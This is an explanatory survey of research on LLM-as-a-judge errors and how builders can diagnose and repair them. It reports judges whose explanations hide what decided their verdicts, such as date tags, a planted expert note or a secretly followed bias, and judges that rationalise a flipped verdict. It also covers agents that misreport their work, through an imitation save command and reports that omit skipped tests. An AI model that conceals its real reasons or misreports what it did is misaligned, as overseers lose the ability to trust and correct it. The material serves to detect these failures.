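Arithmetic is the easiest kind of reasoning to move from a judge to code. Levine and colleagues saw models reject correct answers because the student had written a rounded decimal instead of a fraction and the model converted it wrongly. A few lines of code can compare the two numbers. *RubricEval* suggests rule-based checks for formatting, which judges also handled badly.

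A judge's failure to catch faults in longer arguments is harder to fix. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models mathematical solutions with correct answers but broken reasoning, such as shuffled or missing steps. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of them and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%, although every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The explanations suggest that the models often solved the problem themselves and approved the solution because the answers matched. In four open models, changing only the final answer to a wrong one reversed between 51% and 87% of these mistaken approvals. A possible fix is to withhold the final answer until the judge has checked the steps.

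One of the flawed solutions added invented terms, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", to a simple sum about toy trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and called the terminology unnecessary but harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, also finds that they often mistake good presentation for good content.

A judge can give an AI agent credit for work that only looks finished. In *OmniStepBench*, one model had to save an answer to a file. It wrote text that looked like the command for saving the file but never ran it, and the judge gave full credit because the answer was right. The fix is to check whether the file exists. Liu and colleagues use simple rules like this to flag suspicious passing grades, and a second model reviews each one against the full record of the run.

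A verdict that contradicts its explanation may be a random slip, which running the judge several times will usually expose, but repeated runs don't fix a consistent misunderstanding. Peng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each check of the coding logs. On the 80% of checks that it usually got right, a majority vote brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the other 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

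Other apparent contradictions come from a missing rule. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a school mathematics answer that an expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same algebra mistake and called it a major error, but awarded 11 points. It gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from the mistake, as many teachers would, while the expert did not. The rubric needs to state when such credit applies.

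### Wrong labels

Labels need to be checked as carefully as verdicts. Mao and colleagues corrected unreasonable scores from teachers while classifying their judge's errors. The most careful check of labels comes from a related task, extracting the main diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries. Meijer (2026), in *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability*, used the hospital's main billing code as the label. In about 10% of summaries the label was doubtful, for example because a patient had several valid diagnoses and the hospital had billed another one first. In a first test on 100 summaries, the model's accuracy was 67% against the main code and 85% against any billed code.

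Meijer kept the doubtful cases out of the prompt editing. Otherwise, the model would have learned the hospital's billing habits from the revised prompt, and its measured accuracy might even have risen.

### An invented example: skipped tests

Suppose a judge checks whether a coding agent's final reports are honest about tests the agent skipped. The judge receives each report along with the log of the test run. The rubric reads, "The report must disclose skipped tests. Fail it if it does not." An engineer has labelled 40 reports, and the judge agrees with 30 of the labels. It passes the other ten reports, which the engineer failed. The judge's explanations reveal five different causes for these errors, although the one-sided pattern alone would suggest making the prompt stricter.

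| Reports | Judge's explanation and verdict | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "The log lists three skipped tests. The report leaves them out, but nothing in it is false, so it is honest. PASS" | The judge read "disclose" as "say nothing false" | Reword the criterion |
| 2 | "The log ends with '48 passed, 0 skipped', so there was nothing to disclose. PASS" | The line actually reads "48 passed, 10 skipped" | Have the judge copy the line, and rerun it if a program cannot find that line in the log |
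| 2 | "All 212 tests in the log ran, so the report is complete. PASS" | The system had cut off the end of the log, which lists nine skipped tests | Send the whole log |
| 1 | "The report does not mention the two skipped tests, so it fails to disclose them. PASS" | The verdict contradicts the explanation | Have the judge count the skipped tests and those the report mentions, and let a program set the verdict |
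| 1 | "The last paragraph mentions both of the database tests that the agent skipped. PASS" | The engineer had overlooked the last paragraph | Change the label to pass |

The new rubric reads:

> Fail the report if the log shows a skipped test that the report does not mention, even if every statement in the report is true. Pass the report if it mentions all the skipped tests anywhere in the text, or if the log's final summary shows that there were none. If the log has no final summary, return CANNOT ASSESS.

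The second sentence addresses the four misreadings. The last one covers any logs that still arrive incomplete.

Correcting the label raises agreement from 30 to 31 without any change to the judge. If the new wording fixes all four misreadings, agreement reaches 35, leaving five reports for the other repairs to fix. A blanket instruction to be stricter might have led the judge to fail the mislabeled report, which would have raised measured agreement by introducing a new mistake. The engineer should run the new prompt on all 40 reports, since any edit can make correct verdicts wrong.

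### Published classifications of judge errors

Several studies have sorted judges' errors, though each designed its categories for its own task.

| Study | Errors examined | Categories | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Disagreements on 600 handwritten solutions | For the best model: misread handwriting 87%, misapplied rubric 13% | They read the model's output for each one |
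| Mao and colleagues | 64 scores that were at least 2 points off | Penalty for an error 26, gaps in logic 20, missing or unusual steps 18 | A model proposed categories and experts corrected them |
| Liu and colleagues (*OmniStepBench*) | 143 cases of credit that the record did not support | Agent stuck in a loop 86, reference answer credited 26, imitation command 20, broken output 7, timeout 4 | Rules flagged 182 cases and a second model confirmed 143 |
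| Sun and colleagues | Explanations for flawed solutions with correct answers | Flaw missed, flaw noticed but excused, flaw penalised | A model sorted them and agreed with a person on 74% of 100 |

The proportions depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose to examine. Liu and colleagues looked only for undeserved credit, so their method could not find cases where a judge was too harsh. Also, 124 of their 143 cases came from smaller models running on a single graphics card with limited memory for long tasks. Someone building a judge can use these categories but should count that judge's own errors.

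There is also little evidence that two people would sort the same errors in the same way. For the toy-truck solution, Sun and colleagues' classifier labeled GPT 6 Astra as having noticed the odd reasoning and excused it, partly because it credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution did state the same relation in words, so another reader might call this a generous reading rather than an invention. In a similar task, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) sorted wrong answers to riddles into 13 types, and its annotators reached a kappa of only 0.41, or 0.31 by a stricter count. They agreed much better on whether an answer was correct. Using fewer categories, each tied to a different repair, would probably improve agreement.

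### Sorting hundreds of errors

With hundreds of disagreements, nobody can read every explanation closely. Builders can sort a sample by hand and let a model do the rest:

1. Draw 50 to 100 disagreements at random and write a short note on the cause of each. A cause behind 10% of the errors is almost certain to turn up at least once in 50.
2. Combine the notes into a few categories with written definitions. Have two people sort the sample separately, and revise any definition on which they differ.
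3. Give a model the definitions and have it sort the remaining errors. It needs the judge's input, the explanation and the human reason for each one.
4. Check a sample of the model's choices by hand, then count the errors in each category.
5. Repair the largest group first, run the judge on all the items again and sort the errors that remain.

Snorkel AI's *Improve LLMAJ alignment*, the manual for a commercial tool, describes an automatic version. The tool collects the disagreements for which an annotator has written a reason, and a model groups those with similar reasons. The tool then shows the size of each group and a suggested change to the prompt. According to the manual, users should supply at least ten labelled items with reasons.

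Because the tool groups the reasons that people write, it should be good at finding rules that the prompt lacks, but it can miss differences in how the judge went wrong. In the skipped-tests example, the engineer would have written much the same reason for all ten reports: "It doesn't mention the skipped tests." The tool would probably put all ten in one group and suggest one edit to the prompt, but that edit would suit only four of the reports.

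Raw counts of disagreements can also mislead. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), most disagreements between the judge and people concerned implicit criteria, which cover things a good answer should contain even if the user did not ask for them, but the benchmark has many such criteria. Relative to the size of each category, disagreements were slightly more common on citation quality and on how well an answer combined its sources.

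It sometimes makes sense to fix smaller groups of errors first. The builder should deal with doubtful labels and incomplete inputs before rewording the prompt, even if there are few of them, to avoid fitting the prompt to bad data. A rare error that lets through something dangerous may also matter more than a common one about formatting.

Running a second judge on the same items can help locate the cause of an error. If only one judge makes the error, it probably comes from that model, and switching models may fix it. If several judges make it, the rubric, the input and the label are worth checking. In Peng and colleagues' study, the errors of three of the strongest judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. By contrast, the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors.

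### Errors that the explanations do not show

Studying only the cases where the judge and the label disagree misses items where both are wrong, as does rechecking only the disputed labels. It also misses correct verdicts given for a bad reason. Studying a random sample of the agreements in the same way will turn up some of each.

The judge's explanation may also omit something that influenced its verdict. Sun and colleagues consider this risk greater when the developer releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. A diagnosis based on an explanation is therefore provisional until the repair works. If the judge still passes the four silent reports after the rewording, it probably had some other reason for passing them, even though its explanations pointed to the word "disclose". The engineer should also rerun the old prompt for comparison, because some verdicts change between runs even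 when the prompt stays the same.

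## What if the verdict is right but the reason is wrong?

A judge can agree with the human label and still give a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. An expert preferred the second of two answers because the first, among other faults, never named the product and broke the length limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3 identified the missing name and counted the characters. o3-mini praised the second answer for its emoji and for a heading that labeled the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length.

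These two judges look equally good if measured only by agreement rate. But o3-mini would probably accept a false heading too, so it may well fail on the next item. Its explanation would also make poor advice, because anyone who used it to revise the first answer would add emoji and a heading but still leave out the product's name.

### How common are wrong reasons?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's correct verdict comes with an explanation that misses the deciding reason. It used HelpSteer3, a set of paired answers with human preferences and comments. Gemini 3 Pro condensed the human comments on each pair into one reference reason, then checked whether each judge's explanation contained it.

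| Judge | Verdicts that match the label | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges' accuracy varies by less than six points, but their rate of wrong reasons varies by 47 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but this means little because it also wrote the reference reasons and compared the judges' reasons with them.

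Newer models seem to give the right reason more often. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in programs that simulate physical systems and asked models whether each program was valid. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a program, its explanation missed every planted error 31% of the time. These explanations often identified the strange output but attributed it to the wrong part of the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one planted error, though 3–5% of its explanations still made a false claim about the code. Another model graded the explanations, so these figures depend on that model's accuracy.

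Lai and colleagues also tested whether wrong reasons do harm when a judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are about equally accurate as judges, but a model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's got much worse even as its rewards rose. Across all the judges they used, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained model's quality (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark), while the share of items with both a correct verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison covers only a handful of judges, most of them variants of two Qwen models. Training is also an unusually hard test, because it amplifies whatever the judge rewards by mistake.

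### Netflix's Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning

Wrong reasons do more direct harm when a system uses the judge's explanation as an instruction. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that revising answers with a judge's help consistently improved them, but changes that made a judge more accurate did not always make it more useful. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix relies on such revisions. A model writes short messages telling viewers why a title might suit them, for example by comparing a holiday romance with one they have watched. A judge passes or fails each message. If a message fails, the system adds the judge's explanation to the writing model's prompt and asks for another draft. After three failed revisions, the system drops the message.

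Suppose a message calls a grim thriller funny, and the judge fails it for being too vague. The verdict is right, but the next draft may just add detail about humour the thriller doesn't have.

To prevent this, Kong and colleagues compare the judge's reasons with human ones while refining its rubric. They began with about 900 messages that people had labelled, 54% as fails, each with a written reason. Experts made some of the messages to show a known fault, models wrote others close to the boundary between pass and fail, and others came from the message-writing system itself. Failures are much rarer in real use, so results on this set do not show how often the judge errs there.

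Netflix has three criteria that every message must meet, and a separate judge for each. The guidelines for human raters serve as the first rubric. The method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART), then changes only the rubric and leaves the rest of the judge prompt alone:

1. Run the judge with the current rubric on the training and validation sets.
2. Score the rubric on the validation set and keep it if it is the best so far. Stop if every measure has reached its target.
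3. Collect the messages on which the judge's verdict differs from the human label.
4. Have a meta-judge, a model that evaluates explanations, look at the messages that both the judge and the human failed. If the two reasons for a message do not match, add it to the collection.
5. Give the rubric and the collected messages to a rewriter, which proposes a new rubric.
6. Return to step 1, up to a fixed number of rounds, and finish with the best rubric found.

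Meta-judges existed before this method. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which one model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments. Netflix's meta-judge has an easier task because it can compare each explanation with a reason given by a human.

The score in step 2 combines fail recall and pass recall with a third measure:

reasoning agreement = items that the judge and the human fail for the same reason / items that the human fails

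score = 3 × fail recall + pass recall + reasoning agreement

Fail recall has the largest weight because a bad message that passes will reach viewers, while the system can revise or drop a good message that fails. The judge in the earlier recall example caught 12 of 20 bad items, so its fail recall was 0.60, and its pass recall was 0.90. If 9 of its 12 correct fails have the right reason, reasoning agreement is 9/20 = 0.45 and the score is 1.80 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 3.15 out of 5.

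Catching one more bad item would raise this score by 4/20 if the reason is right and by 3/20 if it is wrong, so a correct fail verdict with a wrong reason still gets three quarters of the credit. When Lai and colleagues retrain judges, they give no credit for a correct verdict with a wrong reason.

RART doesn't examine the reasons for passes, because Netflix's raters only have to write reasons for fails. If the judge passes a good message without noticing anything relevant about it, the method counts that as a success.

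### Did comparing the reasons help?

Kong and colleagues compared RART with a version of the loop that showed the rewriter only the wrong verdicts. They ran each version eight times per criterion, reshuffling the training, validation and test sets each time, and measured the results on held-out messages.

On the first criterion, RART raised fail recall more than the label-only loop did, but it also failed more good messages. On the second, the original rubric was already close to the maximum, and the two methods did equally well. The difference was clearest on the third. Every rubric the label-only loop produced had much lower fail recall and reasoning agreement than the original, so the loop kept essentially the original rubric. RART improved both measures and slightly raised pass recall.

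RART may have done better because it shows the rewriter some bad messages that the judge was right to fail, rather than because it matches the reasons. A rewriter that sees only wrong verdicts might see mostly good messages that the judge failed, and loosen the rubric to let them through, which would explain the collapse in fail recall on the third criterion. Seeing correctly failed messages could discourage that loosening regardless of the explanations. Kong and colleagues don't report a third version of the loop with correctly failed messages added at random, which could separate the two effects. The eight runs also use reshuffles of the same 900 messages, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent experiments.

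Nobody outside Netflix can repeat the study, because the company keeps the three criteria and the names of its models confidential. Kong and colleagues also did not compare RART with general prompt optimisers, which improve prompts for any task. The judge and the meta-judge come from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

The evidence on revision is also incomplete. In a test with 1,000 messages, three of the four writing models achieved at least 80% of their possible gain in pass rate within three or four revisions. The fourth model's messages passed less than half the time after 12 revisions. But the judge that gave the advice also decided what passed, and some drafts would have passed simply because the model had another try. A five-week experiment with tens of millions of Netflix members found small gains in viewing, but it compared the messages with no messages, so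 it can't show whether better reasons contributed.

### Can a model check an explanation?

RART depends on its meta-judge. Kong and colleagues had trained raters decide whether the judge's reason agreed with the human's in 300 pairs, all from messages that both the judge and the human had failed. The meta-judge matched the raters on 98.6% of the pairs, or all but about four. Kong and colleagues do not report how many of the pairs agreed, so some of this match may be due to chance. Lai and colleagues ran a similar check on 53 explanations, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

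Two other studies give much worse results for models that read explanations. The tasks are different, which accounts for much of the gap.

| Study | What the model reads | What it must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | The judge's reason and a human reason | Do they name the same fault? | 98.6% match with human raters |
| Hu and colleagues | Source code and an explanation of a possible vulnerability | Is the explanation sound? | Missed 87% of the cases that a structured audit flagged |
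| Cai and colleagues | An image, a question, an answer and an explanation | Is the answer correct? | Rejected about 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers than without the explanation |

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had models look for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. In one example, a program releases a block of memory and later tries to use it. The model identified this type of bug but attributed it to the wrong function, because an outdated comment suggested that function released the memory. An engineer who trusted the explanation might have patched the wrong line. A second model, asked to check the explanation, also relied on the comment.

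Hu and colleagues therefore built an auditing tool, VERA, that requires the model to record its reasoning in a fixed form listing the variables, each memory operation, each resulting change and the verdict. Ordinary programs do most of the checking, such as testing whether a variable exists in the code and whether the verdict follows from the recorded findings. Model judges that instead read free-form explanations and gave an overall assessment reported no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's program-based checks had found one.

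That figure probably overstates how much the judges missed. The standard came from VERA's own checks, not human labels. Those checks also examined the structured record, whereas the judges read prose, and an entry missing from the record may not correspond to any gap in the prose. The judges were GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, which are well behind the best models now available. VERA also flagged errors about as often in the reasoning behind correct verdicts as in the reasoning behind wrong ones. Many of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses, but many of the flagged errors may also have had no bearing on the verdict.

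The form of the explanation made a large difference. VERA found a contradiction between the findings and the verdict in 65% of records, while the judges reading prose reported almost none. Yet when Hu and colleagues planted such contradictions in structured records, GPT-4.1 caught 86–100% of them, depending on the type. Giving the judges a list of error types to look for in the prose worked less well, as they then reported missing steps in 76–97% of explanations, compared with 26% for VERA.

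Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 judges that can read images assess answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, without reference answers. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, and explanations supporting them. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw a plain explanation, and 28.6% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had no greater effect.

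The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations had mostly made them more lenient. Empty text that sounded like an explanation did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to the specific support the explanations gave for the answer. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Cai and colleagues ran the closed models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

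In both of these studies, the model has to work out for itself what is true about the code or the image. Netflix's meta-judge only has to recognise a fault that a person has already written down, even if the main judge words it differently. Wang and colleagues consider such matching easy even for weaker models, and replacing their matching model with a stronger one barely changed the results. Kong and colleagues warn that the 98.6% does not measure how well the main judge matches people. The method also cannot check the main judge's reasons on new messages in live use until a person has written a reason for each message.

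Without a human's reason to compare against, a checker can still test whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict, but that test catches few wrong verdicts because their explanations usually support them coherently. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to read judges' explanations and say which answer each one favoured, without showing them the answers. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%.

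Agreement among several models cannot replace a human reference either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed on how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was (an alpha of 0.41), but each correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The three human annotators hardly agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.09), so no judge could have matched them closely.

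When no human has given a reason, builders can tell the judge to work out its own answer before assessing someone else's. In Cai and colleagues' tests, judges given this instruction rejected 13% more wrong answers, and judges told to be conservative rejected 25% more. The instruction to be conservative helped Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 points but slightly hurt InternVL3.5-8B, so builders need to test it on their own judge.

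### When more than one reason is valid

Comparing an explanation with a human reason can also produce false alarms. Suppose a message gets a film's genre and setting wrong, and the human mentions only the genre while the judge mentions only the setting. Both reasons are correct, but the meta-judge may report a mismatch, and the rewriter may then change a rubric that was working.

Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the reasons humans give can leave out other valid ones. Lai and colleagues agree that this can happen but think it is rare, because the strongest models' reasons usually match the reference. But Wang and colleagues, who also used HelpSteer3, split the human comments into separate points, allowed each judge five reasons, and found that even the best models covered only about 40% of the human points. The two results are compatible, because Lai and colleagues checked only whether the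 explanation contained the deciding reason. Together, they show that the measured rate of wrong reasons depends heavily on how strict the comparison is.

Builders could reduce these false alarms by asking raters to list every fault they see. They could also let the meta-judge answer "different but valid" and send the rewriter only the explanations that are wrong. A person would have to review the "different but valid" cases, because the models studied by Hu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues did badly at judgments like whether an unlisted fault is real.

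## Does a judge's explanation show why it reached its verdict?

A judge's explanation can sound convincing and still leave out what decided the verdict. An explanation is faithful if it names what decided the verdict, whether or not that was a good reason. When o3-mini preferred an advertisement and cited its emoji as the reason, the reason was poor, but the explanation was faithful if the emoji decided the verdict, as they may have. An explanation can also name a real fault and be unfaithful, if the judge would have rejected the answer anyway for being short. Refinement depends on faithfulness because builders edit the prompt to remove the cause that the explanation names, and the edit won't address the real cause if it was something else.

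### Swapping false tags

Nobody can look up the true cause of a verdict, so the standard test introduces a possible cause:

1. Choose a detail that should make no difference, such as the supposed author of an answer.
2. Make two versions of the item that differ only in that detail.
3. Run the judge on both and compare the verdicts.
4. Where the verdicts differ, check whether the explanations mention the detail.

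If changing a detail changes the judge's verdict but its explanations never mention that detail, they have left out something that mattered. Passing this test proves less, because the test covers only the details someone thought to change.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached a false tag to each text about its source or date, or about its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The date tags labelled one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. Each judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason, then did the same with the tags swapped. For five of the judges, the table shows how many percentage points the date tags shifted their choices towards the "2025" text, and how often their explanations mentioned the date.

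| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Date mentioned | Stories: shift | Date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. It may be sensible to prefer a recent answer to a factual question, but then the explanation should include that reason. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date tags and found no explanation that mentioned the tags.

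Marioriyad and colleagues define shift in two ways. In their methods section, it is the share of verdicts that flip when the tags are swapped. In the notes to their tables, it is the difference between how often the first text wins under each arrangement. The tables must contain differences, because some of the figures for gender are negative and a share cannot be. *The Silent Judge* gives the raw rates behind GPT-4o's 30 points: the judge chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when its tag was "2025" and in 42% when its tag was "1950". At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have flipped, but as many as 86 could have if many of the flips favored the answer tagged "1950". The figure therefore measures the tag's net effect, and it could be near zero even if verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

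Explanations can also mention a tag that has no visible influence on the verdict. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual verdicts, although the tag shifted those verdicts by only 3 points. Someone who relied on the explanations would have investigated ethnicity in Qwen's verdicts and missed the date's effect on GPT-4o's.

The mention rates are also hard to compare because they cover every pair, including those where the tag made no difference. A perfectly open judge would need to mention the date only where it affected the verdict, so a judge that mentions it in 57% of pairs is not necessarily more honest than one that mentions it in 30%. Rates of zero are much easier to interpret.

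*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting mentions only in pairs where the decision flipped. It also automates the search for influences. One model reads a sample of the inputs and suggests features that might matter, and a model then adds or removes each feature in many inputs. A statistical test checks whether the flips go mostly in one direction. The influence counts as hidden if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

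The seven models in that study decided on job, loan and university applications instead of judging texts, but builders could use the same method on a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 approved otherwise identical loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but decided that good credit outweighed it in the other. When the researchers instructed a model to follow a bias secretly, their method detected the bias in 85% of cases.

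### Tests on newer judges

Most of these judges are old models, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 alongside two open models. The judges could query a database, open files or run code to check the work of AI agents. The researchers ran each judge three times on an item and took the majority verdict. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten.

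An expert's opinion is better evidence than a made-up date, so giving it some weight is not absurd. The note also corrected some of the judges' mistakes. With Sonnet 4.6, it overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. But these judges could check the facts themselves, and often did before siding with the note.

Their explanations ranged from open to misleading. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the work anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." That explanation is faithful, and anyone reading it would know to remove the note. In another case, an agent had to write three different, non-empty editing macros, and its work met every stated requirement. While checking the work, the judge speculated that the earlier reviewer had probably objected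 to two very simple macros. Its final explanation presented their simplicity as a fault that violated the "spirit" of the task. A builder who read only that explanation, and not the judge's log of its checks, might have added a sentence about simple macros to the rubric instead of removing the note.

Brown and colleagues had three models classify the overturned verdicts. One was Opus 4.7, so it also classified its own mistakes. In 75% of Opus 4.7's cases and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had stated the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. In the rest, the judge invented evidence or stopped searching too soon, and both errors were more common in the open models. The categories don't record whether the explanation mentioned the note, so they don't give a mention rate to compare with GPT-4o's, which was zero. They do show that recent judges remain easy to influence, and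 that the influence is visible in some of their explanations.

The wording of the note also mattered. Stating that a fault was present influenced Sonnet 4.6 far more than telling it to check for the fault, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". In a judge's prompt, a line such as "these replies usually omit the fee" may therefore push the judge towards finding that fault, whereas "check whether the reply omits the fee" is less likely to do so.

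### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined the text of the explanations more closely. They had five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare pairs of summaries under five conditions.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | Two summaries without tags |
| Truth | Tags naming one summary as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software |
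| Flip | The same tags, swapped |
| Placebo | An official-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped tags first, then the original ones, with a chance to revise the verdict |

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so any systematic preference came from the tags or from chance differences in wording.

When a tag left the verdict unchanged, the explanation often changed anyway. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They define the scale as follows:

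change = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and runs from −1 to 1. A change of 0.75 would need a similarity of −0.5, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The paper also defines a measure for the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and the figure may be that share instead. Either way, rewording alone proves little, since almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the output.

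A second, more informative measure estimates how often the explanation's wording leaned towards the summary that the tag favoured, even though the verdict had not changed. This happened in about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama 3.1 8B's, but in at most about 10% for the other three judges. On the two susceptible models, the meaningless badge had about as much effect as the tags.

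Comparing a judge's explanations before and after a prompt edit can mislead builders, because the new explanations may use the new rubric's language while the verdicts still depend on the same factors as before.

### Recording evidence before scoring

The remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose is called Proof-Before-Preference, and it splits the judgment into stages:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with a quotation for every note. It may not give scores or a verdict yet.
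2. The system locks the notes so that the judge cannot change them.
3. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only the notes.
4. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and a one-sentence explanation must refer to the notes.

The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma 2 9B, on 1,000 pairs.

| Tags | Ordinary prompt: first wins / second wins / tie | Evidence first: first wins / second wins / tie |
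|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Original | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Swapped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

The tags changed hundreds of verdicts with the ordinary prompt but almost none with the evidence-first prompt. In the reveal-after condition, the five judges reversed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 5–22% with the evidence-first prompt.

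These results are weaker than they look. Under the ordinary prompt, the original and the swapped tags both pushed Gemma towards the first summary, so it was not simply following what the tags stated. The new procedure returned a tie more than 90% of the time, which was appropriate here because two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that nearly always answers "tie" will appear immune to any influence, and testing it on near-identical summaries does not show whether it would still recognise a real difference. The study gives no confidence intervals.

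A similar remedy did little for a stronger judge. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a checklist that required it to work out the criteria, cite specific evidence for each and pass the work only if every criterion had support. With the checklist, the false note overturned 16% of correct verdicts instead of 18%. The checklist probably failed because the judge usually already had the right evidence and set it aside.

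Adding a sentence saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable, with instructions for the judge to reach its own conclusion, worked better. It cut overturned verdicts from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of mistakes that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the sentence knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see. When a tag or note has no bearing on quality, the simplest fix is to remove it from the judge's input, but builders cannot do that with length, style or other features of the answer itself.

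### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation is not necessarily unfaithful because it omits an influence. Any short account of a model's computation must leave things out, but it can still describe part of what happened. They tested this on models that wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When small models followed a hint, at least 80% of their explanations did not mention it.

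Their first argument is that if a model leaves out the hint merely for brevity, some of its other attempts at the same question should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two small Llama models. The small models almost never mentioned hints hidden in the question's metadata, however many attempts they made.

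Their second argument is that the written reasoning can carry a hint's influence without naming it. To measure this, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written while the hint was there:

indirect effect = probability of the hinted answer given the reasoning written with the hint − its probability given the reasoning written without the hint

This effect was clearly above zero for all the small models under the professor hint, so the reasoning helped produce the answer and didn't just justify it afterwards.

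How much of this applies to judges depends partly on whether they give the reason before or after the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* required judges to give their choice before their reason. A reason written after the choice cannot have helped to produce it, so the second argument does not apply to those explanations. They might still be incomplete because the prompt asked for a brief reason, but if the date decided a verdict, even a brief reason should have mentioned it.

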